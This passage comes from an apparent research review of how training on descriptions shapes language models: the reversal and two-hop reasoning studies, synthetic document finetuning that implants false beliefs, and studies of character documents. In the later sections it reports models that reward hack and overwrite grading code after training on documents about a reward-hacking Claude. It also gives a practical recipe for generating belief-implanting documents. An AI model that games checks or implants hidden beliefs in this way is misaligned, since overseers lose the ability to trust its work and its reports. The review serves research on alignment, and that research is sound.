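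| Task | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Smallest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Say the fixed phrase | 100% | 60% |
| Give the antonym | 70% | 0% |
| Give the calling code | 60% | 0% |
| Label the sentiment | 10% | 10% |
| Extract the name | 10% | 0% |
| Answer in German | 0% | 0% |
| Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

The smallest model's average of 10 percent comes almost entirely from the fixed phrase, the task closest to recall. The largest model gains most on antonyms and calling codes, which a larger model has learned more about in any case. Neither model answered in German, although a Llama model learned to once reinforcement learning rewarded German answers.

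Scores after training can therefore rise with model size partly because larger models are better at the task, which raises the ceiling, and partly because training closes a larger share of the gap between the control and the ceiling. In an invented example, the control scores zero at both sizes. A small model does a task 20 percent of the time with the description in the prompt and 10 percent after training on it, while a large model scores 80 and 40 percent. The large model's score after training is four times as high, but training closes half the gap in both cases, so the large model is better at the task without being better at learning from descriptions.

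Berglund and colleagues compared their own models' accuracy with and without the description in the prompt. Accuracy was consistently higher with it, and the gap was wider for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model than for the 6.7-billion-parameter one. The ratio between the two scores followed no consistent pattern, and the team would like to see larger models and less noisy experiments. They found the same rise in accuracy with model size on another set of tasks, which they had chosen by an automatic procedure. The rise is therefore real, but it doesn't establish that larger models are better at turning descriptions into behavior.

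### Why varied wording makes a fact retrievable

GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text before the chatbot experiments began, which makes it hard to see why paraphrases help. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on invented facts. They generated biographies of 100,000 people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and a work city determined by the employer. A typical biography covers these six facts in six sentences, beginning "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." After pretraining on all the biographies, the models learned to answer questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and were then tested on the same questions about the other half.

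When each person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models memorized the text, predicting the first token of each fact correctly more than 99 percent of the time. They also learned the answers for the people in the finetuning set. For everyone else, they answered correctly 9.7 percent of the time on average, and much of that came from the birth date, which always came right after the name.

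The outcome changed when the pretraining text stated the same facts in more than one way.

| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about people not in the finetuning set |
|---|---|
| One entry per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five entries in different words, fixed order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five entries in different words and random orders | 96.6% |

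Reordering helped more than rewording, even though a shuffled entry contains the same sentences. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the models' internal states at different points in a biography. With one fixed entry per person, a classifier could identify the employer about 2 percent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. The model had learned something closer to "a person born on October 2, 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta", without attaching the employer to Anya, and a question that contains only her name supplies none of those cues. With five reworded and shuffled entries, the classifier could identify all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had mentioned any of them, because shuffling had left the name as the only cue that was always there.

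This is a strong argument for blaming the training text, but more repetition and a larger model did not help. Allen-Zhu and Li went up to 1,350 passes through the data and a model with 682 million parameters, and they tried many finetuning settings, but none of this fixed the single-entry models. The models also had enough capacity. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later paper in the same series, estimates that a language model can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. By that estimate, the smallest model in the biography experiments, with 124 million parameters, could hold about 248 million bits. Each invented person needs roughly 50 bits, given the number of possible dates, cities, universities and employers, so all 100,000 need about 5 million. The model therefore had about fifty times the capacity it needed, but it still stored the facts in a form that the questions did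 not bring out.

Two other changes also helped. When questions and answers about half the people were included in pretraining instead of coming afterwards, the models correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the others, even when each person had a single fixed biography. Varying the biographies of only some people also raised accuracy on the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the people with varied biographies to celebrities, about whom the internet holds many differently written accounts. Pretraining on text about many celebrities should therefore help when a new fact is added to a large model, but GPT-3 had such pretraining and still failed when trained on 300 copies of the Pangolin sentence.

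Paraphrasing did not help in the reversal experiments, where every paraphrase kept the name and the description in the same order. In the biographies too, every entry starts with the name and every question supplies it. Training on varied wording helps a model recall a fact from the cue that all the versions share, but it does little for a question that gives the fact and asks for the cue.

### Descriptions that compete with demonstrations

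Answering a question about Anya is still a form of recall. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) returned to behavior and tested what happens when descriptions and demonstrations conflict. This can easily happen, for example when developers train an assistant on thousands of sample conversations and on a rule that the conversations don't illustrate.

In their first task, a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters saw demonstrations in which an assistant gave advice about broken objects, such as chairs, and refused to give any about injured body parts. The training data also included statements, in 200 phrasings, that chatbots should answer questions about certain body parts that did not appear in the demonstrations. Every refusal began with "Sorry" and every piece of advice with "Sure", so the team could measure the effect from the probabilities of those two words:

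$$\text{effect} = \log\frac{p(\text{Sure})}{p(\text{Sorry})} \text{ with descriptions} \;-\; \log\frac{p(\text{Sure})}{p(\text{Sorry})} \text{ without.}$$

For statements telling the chatbot to refuse, Meinke and Evans flipped the sign, so a positive number always means a shift toward the description. The average over 20 runs was 0.58 nats (natural-log units), with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 0.36. This multiplies the odds of "Sure" by about 1.8. Meinke and Evans describe it as moving from a 1 percent to a 3 percent chance of giving advice, but a shift of 0.58 nats raises 1 percent to slightly less than 2 percent. Either way the effect was tiny, even though the descriptions far outnumbered the 24 demonstrations.

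The second task was designed to show the effect of model size. The models wrote short profiles of teachers, each starting with "Male" or "Female". In the demonstrations, about 80 percent of teachers from European countries were men and about 80 percent of those from African countries were women, or the reverse. Descriptions then stated the opposite about a country that the demonstrations left out, for example that almost all teachers in Italy are women. A model that followed the demonstrations would make 20 percent of Italian teachers women, and one that followed the description would make about 90 percent women. The last column below gives the probability that each measured effect implies for a model that starts at exactly 20 percent.

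| Model | Parameters | Effect (nats) | 20% becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.4 billion | 0.31 | 25% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 23% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.52 | 30% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1.46 | 52% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.99 | 40% |

Making GPT-3 more than 400 times larger raised the result from about 25 to about 30 percent. The effect was much larger in the Llama models, and largest in the smaller of the two. The comparison between families is rough, since the team trained the Llama models on their own machines and GPT-3 through OpenAI's service. Still, the table shows no apparent size threshold at which models begin to use descriptions.

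Even a small model can write "Male" or "Female", so the teacher task comes close to measuring the share closed by itself, and that share barely rose with model size. This suggests that much of the improvement with size on the chatbot tasks came from larger models being better at antonyms and calling codes. However, the chatbot descriptions had no competing demonstrations, while the teacher descriptions did. A larger model might learn more from both the descriptions and the demonstrations, and the two effects could partly cancel.

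The closeness of words like "Italy" and "female" in the text does not fully explain the small effects. Half of the descriptions were negative, such as "almost no teachers in Italy are men," which counted as favoring women. The effect was smaller but mostly still statistically significant when the descriptions used "women" and "men" instead of the words the model had to write, or named a country's largest cities instead of the country. Meinke and Evans take these results as evidence of rudimentary reasoning from facts that were not in the prompt.

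Their third task used weather reports. Descriptions of a month as sunny or rainy moved the forecast by 0.34 nats, enough to raise a 20 percent chance of rain to 26 percent. In one variant, rain depended on whether the year was even or odd. The models learned that pattern and extended it to years they had not seen, but the descriptions had no measurable effect (−0.01 ± 0.22 over four runs). The team found this surprising and offers no explanation. The four runs make an effect as large as 0.34 unlikely in this variant, but they don't rule out one half that size.

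### Which features of documents matter

The chatbot and teacher experiments used lists of one-sentence statements. In *Believe it or not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead used synthetic document finetuning to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, and tested how deeply the model came to believe them. One of these facts was that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F. For each fact, they wrote a detailed account of a world in which it is true, and a language model then generated documents set in that world. In an appendix, they varied the documents one feature at a time.

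They started with poor documents that were vague, contradicted the background account in places and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled "[Name Here]" placeholders. They then had the language model Claude revise the set with a different goal each time. Making the documents consistent with the account and making them state the claim more clearly and directly each helped substantially. Making them more realistic mattered much less. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but this revision often also made the documents more generic, so its effect is hard to interpret.

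The finding on credibility seems to conflict with another of the chatbot experiments, in which Berglund and colleagues got GPT-3 to favor a reliable source. Two fictional news outlets described the same chatbots differently, and other training documents showed which outlet was right more often. After training, the model repeated the better outlet's description for new chatbots at least 92 percent of the time, when that outlet had been right at least three-quarters of the time. The results probably differ because GPT-3's training data included evidence about which outlet to believe, which an impressive name on a document does not provide.

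Slocum and colleagues also tested variety, keeping the total at 40,000 documents and changing only how many different prompts had produced them. At one extreme, the documents were all paraphrases of the background account. Variety made little difference when models were asked directly about the implanted fact, but models trained on more varied documents were much better at applying it to related matters. Models trained on the same number of tokens of plain explanatory text about the fact also did worse than those trained on the documents.

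Invented conversations between a user and an assistant instilled the belief as well as documents did, as long as the model trained on both sides of the conversation. Training only on the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice, produced a weaker belief.

The more plausible the model already found a claim, the easier the claim was to implant. The probability the model assigned to the false answer before training accounted for around 60 percent of the variation between facts on most tests. The model's own plausibility ratings were a weaker predictor. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, stayed fragile even with the best documents.

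### How much text, and how large a model

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and belief in the least plausible claims kept rising up to 40,000. Repeating a smaller set could substitute for more documents only when the claim was plausible. With 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 and the same number of training steps, belief in one implausible claim was 50 percent rather than 80 percent.

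These amounts are far larger than those of 2023. Three hundred one-sentence paraphrases probably come to fewer than 10,000 tokens, and 40,000 documents come to about 20 million. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviors for testing methods of finding them, also uses 40,000 documents per behavior, built around a story in which researchers discover the behavior in a fictional model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that needs only 200 to 500 documents per fact, because the fact stays in the model's instructions during training and the documents only have to teach the model to accept it. This worked better than a prompt alone, but the models gave up the belief more easily when challenged with arguments than models trained in the ordinary way on 10,000 documents. The result is also of a different kind, because the fact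 is in the prompt and does not have to come from the weights.

More text also has a drawback. Slocum and colleagues found that their models brought up the implanted fact in answers to questions that had little to do with it. Cutting the set from 40,000 to 8,000 documents strongly reduced this but also weakened the belief. A better compromise was to mix in an equal amount of ordinary web text and start each synthetic document with a marker that the model did not have to predict.

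Given the difference between the old and new amounts of text, some early null results probably came from using too little. But too little text can't easily explain every null result. OpenAI's midtraining, which had no clear effect on tests of models acting as agents, used about 17 times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used for one fact. The amounts are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's documents had to convey how an AI behaves across many situations, which is much more to teach than a baking temperature.

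Evidence for a minimum model size depends just as much on what the model has to learn. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and belief stayed level or rose with size. Belief also rose with size across OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which the team trained on invented conversations because OpenAI's service does not accept plain documents. The smallest GPT-3 model shifted its teacher profiles a little. Yet the smallest model that Baines and colleagues trained, with 4 billion parameters, did not respond to the charter documents. Choosing which ship to send out under a charter takes more skill than naming a baking temperature. To tell whether the small model lacked that skill or failed to learn from the documents, a tester would have to check whether it could follow the charter when given it in the prompt.

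## The view that the knowledge is stored but the test does not draw it out

The third view is that training on descriptions does store usable knowledge, but testers miss it because their questions do not draw it out. Some of the reversal results suggest this. Lin and colleagues' models could pick a name from four options when they could not write it unaided, and recent models had a smaller gap between direct and reverse questions when they could reason before answering.

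The strongest evidence for this view comes from experiments in which models learned two facts separately. In several of them, the models could recall each fact perfectly and could combine the two when they wrote out their reasoning, but not when they had to answer immediately.

### One question in two conditions

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented people, each with a spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The models were trained on the two facts in separate examples. Answering the test question requires combining them: "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

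In one condition, the model is instructed to answer step by step, and it writes that the person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing. The text before the spouse's name resembles the training examples about Russ's marriage, so "Hay" is the likely next word. Once the model has written "Hay", the text resembles the training examples about Hay's birth, so "Showing" becomes likely. The model retrieves one fact at a time, each from the same cue as in training.

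In the other condition, the instructions tell the model to give only the answer, so its first word must be "Showing". That word never follows a mention of Russ in the training examples. Before it writes anything, the model has to work out that Russ's spouse is Hay and then find Hay's birthplace.

Balesni and colleagues made 693 groups of person, spouse and city. For 450 of them, the training data contained the single facts and the joined question, answered once with written steps and once without, which gave the models a chance to learn what a joined question requires. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts in training and were tested on the joined questions. Every training question and answer appeared in 30 paraphrases, which made 68,580 training examples in all.

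The team trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the new joined questions when they could write out the steps. GPT-4o did somewhat worse than GPT-4o mini on these questions, which the team suspects has to do with OpenAI's finetuning service. Without written steps, all four scored at chance on the joined questions.

As in the reversal experiments, accuracy at chance could hide a small gain in the probability of the right answer. For Llama and Qwen, the team checked this by comparing the loss on the right answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. The two were nearly identical throughout training. Training on the facts that Russ married Hay and that Hay was born in Showing had not made the models more likely to give Showing than any other city as the birthplace of Russ's spouse.

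This result is hard to explain by a lack of training text or by model size. The models had learned every fact from the paraphrases, and GPT-4o did no better than a model with 8 billion parameters. The result is also consistent with the two-document version of the Pangolin test, on which the best model scored 9 percent.

### Settings in which models join facts

Balesni and colleagues then looked for conditions in which Llama 3 8B could join facts without writing, and found three.

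In the first case, the two facts about each couple appeared in the same training document, with the marriage before the birthplace, and the model answered some joined questions correctly. Its accuracy held up when the document mentioned the couple's heights and love of climbing between the two facts. Accuracy fell when facts about three other couples came between them, and with ten it fell to chance, although the loss was still slightly better than chance. The team suspects that the model did not need two steps here, because if Russ and Showing appear in one document, training can teach the model to predict Showing directly from Russ.

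In the second setting, the team did no finetuning and put the facts in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other couples. The model again scored above zero. It did not have to retrieve anything from its weights, because it could draw on both sentences at once.

The third setting is the most informative. The team finetuned the model only on facts that link invented people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked the model about the real things, such as who created Nadia's favorite language. The model had learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. No document mentioned Nadia and Odersky together, so the model could not have memorized the answer or found a shortcut to it.

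Across 17 such datasets and 63 types of question, Llama recalled more than 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. Without written steps, it correctly answered about 20 percent of the questions that required joining a new fact with a real one. Even a model that joined facts perfectly would have scored only about 65 percent, because it could not use real facts it did not know, so Llama reached roughly a third of the possible score. Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence that language models can reason in two steps internally. They were surprised that one real fact made such a difference, and their preliminary experiments ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases as the reason.

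### Why the second look-up can come too late

A transformer processes a prompt through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below, and makes one pass up the stack for each word it writes. To answer a two-hop question in one pass, the model must find the linking item (Hay, or Scala) in some layer and then look up the second fact in a higher one. If the first look-up finishes too high in the stack, or the upper layers do not hold the second fact, the model cannot answer correctly in that pass.

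Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this sequence in six Llama and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 questions from real facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the linking item is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer from a fragment, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". They then separated the questions a model answered correctly from those it got wrong despite knowing both single facts.

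To see what a model had worked out by a given layer, they copied its internal state at that layer into a second prompt that makes the model describe whatever the state represents. If the model described John Lennon, it had completed the first step. This method found the linking item in 41 to 78 percent of cases, mostly in the early layers. In the 40-layer Llama 2 model, the linking item first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the final answer around layer 17. In four of the six models, the linking item appeared later on average when the model answered wrongly.

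The team then tested whether the failures came from running out of layers. They took the internal state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the model continue, so that it could use the early layers again. For 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position in the prompt, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. The weights had not changed, so the model must already have stored what it needed. However, the figures show only how many failures were recoverable in principle, because one can tell which pair works only by knowing the answer. Biran and colleagues say that written reasoning would be a far more effective way to get better answers.

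The order of facts across a model's layers doesn't alone explain the failure on invented facts. Balesni and colleagues reasoned that if training scattered facts evenly through the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have scored about 50 percent. They also forced the order by training the marriages into the lower layers of Llama and the birthplaces into the layers above, but accuracy stayed at chance. They then added a second training target that rewarded the model for representing the spouse internally when it read a joined question. The model learned to do this for the questions it trained on but not for new ones.

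They propose that the linking item has to play two roles. When the model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns an internal state suited to writing the word "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to start from the word "Hay" in its input. The state suited to writing a word may not work as a starting point for the next look-up. Writing the word and reading it back removes the mismatch. Wang and Sun proposed a very similar split between reading and writing a name to explain the reversal curse.

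Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found support for this idea in a small eight-layer model. They trained it from scratch on artificial facts so that they controlled everything it was trained on. The training data contained every fact on its own, but only some of the facts appeared in two-hop examples. The model eventually answered new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop examples. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model never learned to use it in a two-hop answer, however long training went on. Whether the first fact had appeared in two-hop examples mattered much less.

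Their explanation is that when the model answers a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into a word, so training on single facts never teaches the upper layers to look anything up. On this account, the lower layers find the linking item in a two-hop question, and the upper layers have to do the second look-up, which they can do only for facts they learned through two-hop examples. Consistent with this, the upper layers' computation was almost linear on single-fact questions and more complicated on two-hop ones.

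Two remedies worked. In the first, the team trained the upper layers on the neglected single facts, presented as internal states instead of words. The model then did much better on the questions it had failed, though it had seen no new two-hop examples. In the second, they built a looped model that runs the same four layers twice, so the facts stored in the lower layers are available again on the second pass. This model answered all types of two-hop question.

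These results suggest why Llama could find the creator of Nadia's favorite language but not the birthplace of Russ's spouse. Pretraining text discusses Scala in many contexts, and some of them probably required the model to use facts about Scala without seeing its name. The model had seen Hay's birthplace only as an isolated fact. Nobody has tested this explanation directly in a large model. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a study of chains of several facts, treats it as an open question whether large models take the steps one at a time or store the combined relation as a unit.

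### Successes and failures that mislead

Balesni and colleagues warn, based on their experiments, that tests of two-hop reasoning can produce both spurious successes and spurious failures. If a test uses only well-known facts, a model may answer correctly because its training data contained the answer or stated both facts in one document, and a researcher may mistake this for reasoning. A model tested only on invented facts may fail completely, leading the researcher to conclude wrongly that models cannot reason internally at all.

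In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give an example of a shortcut. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may answer "the United States" because her name and that country often appear together, without considering the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training. This is difficult to do thoroughly because the pretraining text is enormous and, for most commercial models, secret.

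The opposite error matters more for research on descriptions, because most experiments in the field finetune models on invented facts. A model can't have memorized answers about invented facts beforehand, but these facts appear in a few similar documents, whereas real facts appear in many contexts over a long pretraining. A null result with invented facts might not hold for facts that a developer adds during pretraining.

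Newer models do much better on real facts. Ryan Greenblatt's post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses questions that chain facts through numbers, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" He designed them so that guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5 percent of the time and the facts were unlikely to appear together. Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8 percent of the whole set right when allowed to reason, so the questions can be answered. GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions right when it had to answer immediately.

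| Model, answering at once | Extra tokens after the question | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | None | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Counting from 1 to 300 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Counting from 1 to 300 | 60% | 34% |

The extra tokens carry no information about the question, but they give the model more positions at which to compute before it must answer. No model scored much above chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because Google does not let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt had to induce it to answer directly, and he estimates a little under a 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated its scores.

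In September 2026, Rohan Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions, many of which he wrote. One family of questions in his post, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without ...*, shows how accuracy changes as the reasoning chain grows. Each question starts from a city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in that inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Only the description of the city changes.

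| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Each model answered each question 20 or 50 times, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. Subramani describes the study as informal. He suspects that Astra does better because its design is looped, which would fit the remedy that Zhang and colleagues found in their small model. He says OpenAI attributes the gain to a more intelligent model, an explanation he finds unsatisfying. He offers no test to decide between the two explanations.

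Models can also attempt tasks other than multi-hop questions without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks that include mathematics, coding and tool use, with written reasoning blocked. It rates each question by how long a person would need to solve it. Subramani cites early indications that, without written reasoning, Astra can complete tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, compared with 2 to 3 minutes for earlier models.

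The trend supports the view that testers have underestimated what models store. But all these questions use facts that appear many times in pretraining text, so the results don't show whether Astra could combine two facts that a developer had just added through finetuning, which is the case that matters for descriptions.

### Naming a chatbot from its replies

The Pangolin test gives a model a chatbot's name and checks whether the model shows that chatbot's behavior. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) reverses this by showing a model the behavior and asking for the name. Abduction means inferring the explanation that best fits an observation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it rained. It is out of context when the candidate explanations appear only in the training data.

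They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three fictitious chatbots, and checked that none contained an example of the chatbot's behavior. The chatbots were Pangolin; Albatross, which answers only "yes" or "no" and always wrongly; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The test prompt was a conversation in which the assistant had already replied as one of the chatbots would, followed by a question about its name and behavior.

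After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time. Without any replies, it did so 49 percent of the time, so the replies added about 35 points. The next most common name, Axolotl, came up less than 1 percent of the time. The descriptions alone had a clear effect, which a tester who looked only for German replies from a model called Pangolin could have missed.

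GPT-4o identified Pangolin from its replies, but not Albatross or Axolotl. It named Axolotl less often after seeing words that begin with vowels than before. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. The team notes that the names Albatross and Axolotl take more tokens to write than Pangolin, but that this would not explain why GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behavior more reliably than the others'.

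A second experiment measured whether the descriptions made the behavior easier to learn. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a rising share of words beginning with vowels, and compared it with a copy that had never read about Axolotl. The model that had read the descriptions reached a 50 percent share after four rounds, while the other needed all seven. GPT-4o mini showed no difference. In the first rounds, the GPT-4o model that had read the descriptions also called itself Axolotl more often, though nothing in those rounds mentioned the name. It did so less in later rounds, possibly because the new training overwrote what it had learned from the descriptions.

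Imran and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may reason in two internal steps, from the German replies to "this assistant answers in German" and from there to Pangolin. Or training may simply have placed the name and the description close together in the model's internal space, so that German text activates both. One way to distinguish the two, which the team did not try, is to ask questions such as which chatbot would *not* have written these replies. A model that reasons in steps should also manage these questions, whereas association alone would not help.

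### Whether knowledge that must be written out is a limit in itself

A critic can accept all these results and still reject the conclusion. On this view, a model that can use two facts together only after writing one of them down has not learned them the way a person who knows both has. Its inability to combine them is a limit of training on separate descriptions, and the test measures that limit correctly.

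Balesni and colleagues' data give this objection some support. The models were good at writing out the steps partly because their training data included worked answers for 450 groups. When the team retrained Llama 3 8B without those answers, it still recalled the single facts but became much worse at the joined questions, even when it could write out its reasoning. The written chain can also be read as two acts of recall in a row, each starting from the cue that training had paired with the answer. This reading is compatible with the view that models learn wording.

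Unlike ordinary situations, a joined question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" also shows the model which facts to look up and in which order. A customer who asks Pangolin about the weather gives no hint that the language of the reply matters, so the model would have to recall the description unprompted. Even recalling it may not be enough, since Baines and colleagues' models sometimes quoted the shipping charter and then violated it.

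Defenders of this view reply that many current models write out their reasoning by default, so a test that forbids writing is stricter than normal use. They also point to the experiments that repeated early layers or retrained the upper ones, which show that the obstacle can lie in how information travels through the network, even when the facts are intact. Both points are sound, but they don't fully support the view. If "stored" means only that some prompt will bring the knowledge out, a simple recall test already proves it, and nobody disputes that models can pass one. The view is interesting only if descriptions also change a model in some way that is relevant to its behavior and that ordinary tests miss. The faster learning of Axolotl's style suggests that they do.

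### What each view predicts

On all three views, models can usually repeat what they have read. The views differ on five points that researchers can check for any set of descriptions: how large the effect on behavior is, whether it survives later training, what happens when examples conflict with the descriptions, whether the descriptions cause changes that ordinary tests miss, and how well results replicate.

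| Point of difference | Models learn wording | Text or model too small | Test misses the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | Near zero wherever the situation differs from the documents, with any amount of text | Grows with the amount and variety of text and with model size | Small on direct tests, large when the model can write out its reasoning or gets the right cue |
| Survival | Later training soon removes any effect on behavior, and recitation may remain | Effects of a larger body of text last longer | Behavior fades but returns with a suitable prompt or a little retraining |
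| Conflict with examples | Examples win, since they train the tested behavior directly | The outcome depends on how much there is of each | Examples set the default, and the model can still apply the description when something prompts it to |
| Hidden change | None, so the model learns the behavior no faster than a control | A small change that grows with the amount of text | A substantial change, visible in faster learning or in internal states |
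| Repeatability | Steady failure, with odd successes where a prompt resembles the documents | Large differences between seeds at first, which shrink as text is added | Similar knowledge in every seed, with scores that swing with the prompt |

Each of the three views can be right about different descriptions, and a single result rarely distinguishes them because a small effect is consistent with all three. The most informative experiments change one thing and hold the rest fixed. They add text, let the same model write out its reasoning, or train it further alongside a control.

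## How much documents about an AI's character change its behavior

Several teams have trained models on thousands or millions of documents about what an AI is like and then measured how the models behaved. The changes they report range from less than 1 percentage point to more than 35. Part of that spread comes from differences between the tests, since some ask the model to pick one of two answers and others give it a task with files to work through.

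### How researchers make the documents

Researchers usually begin with a short account of an imagined world, called a universe context. For *AuditBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote one for each of 14 hidden behaviors of a fictional model, PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts. Its instructions included a sample in which an Oxford study finds strange preferences in the models that score an AI's answers during reinforcement learning. Other laboratories repeat the study, people share AI-written recipes with unwanted chocolate in them, and a late-night television show runs a segment about it.

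For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that could mention it, such as a news article, a research abstract or a forum thread. It then proposes several ideas for each type and writes several documents for each idea. Ten facts with 40 types each, 20 ideas per type and five documents per idea would produce 40,000 documents. Teams often have a model critique and rewrite each document as a last step. The procedure is common enough that Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes adjustments to a "standard" recipe.

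In *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which describes work on Gemini 3 Flash, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind consider the rewriting step the most important. Many of their early documents told the same story, in which a character criticizes Gemini and then realizes that Gemini was right. Their best documents came from an account that listed Gemini's traits and explained how to weigh them against each other and when not to follow them. They suspect that if every document a model reads contains an occasion for a trait, the model learns to show that trait everywhere.

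### Rare misbehavior in tasks

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports an experiment, led by Nathan Hu, on whether training on documents changes what models do in tasks. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate two sets of documents. One set, of 149.9 million tokens, assumed that Claude will "ALWAYS reward hack when given the chance", and the other, of 92.3 million tokens, assumed that Claude never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking about equally often and neither demonstrates it, so each is a good control for the other.

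The team trained several base models on the documents and gave them tasks that invited reward hacking. In one task, the models had to write a highly persuasive phone review, and a classifier judged whether the review played down reported faults. The models could first reason in a scratchpad that the team told them was hidden from oversight. The prompt also contained examples of good behavior.

In the largest model, documents about a Claude that reward hacks raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and documents about a Claude that does not lowered it to 3.5 percent. In a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the first set raised the rate from 4.1 to 7.2 percent and the second lowered it to 2.9 percent. The second-largest model did not hack more after the first set, and the team could not explain why. The smallest did not hack less after the second set, probably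 because it often went off task.

The rate of hacking nearly doubled, but the model still hacked in only about one task in eleven, whereas a model that behaved as the documents describe would hack in every task. More text of the same kind would probably not have raised the rate further, because most of the change came in the first 59 million tokens and the rate peaked there. However, the team says that the peak may have come from the way the learning rate changed during training.

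The documents had a larger effect on what the models wrote in the scratchpad. In the largest model, the share of scratchpads with reasoning about maximizing reward rose from 0.5 to 7.3 percent after the first set. The second set reduced hacking but also raised this share, to 2.2 percent, apparently because some of its documents claimed that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. After the first set, reasoning about reward increased steadily with model size, but hacking did not.

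Hu and colleagues also tested for a rarer and more serious behavior, overwriting grading code so that any answer would pass. They gave Haiku models simple programming problems along with grading code that the models could edit. A model trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude, and then rewarded only for the format of its answers, tried to overwrite the code in 0.09 percent of cases and succeeded in 0.03 percent. A model not trained on the documents tried in 0.02 percent. With more realistic post-training, these attempts fell to zero or close to it, and the remaining effects on milder behavior were much weaker.

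Because the models could write out their reasoning, these results don't show out-of-context reasoning in the strict sense. The team also tested whether models agreed with a user's politics, this time without a scratchpad. The documents still had some effect after format training and after reinforcement learning, but none after supervised post-training.

### Choosing between two described actions

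Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 500 billion tokens of web text and a further 50 billion in midtraining. For two models, they added documents about AIs that behave well or badly in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 percent of the training data. A third model received none of these documents, and a fourth trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out.

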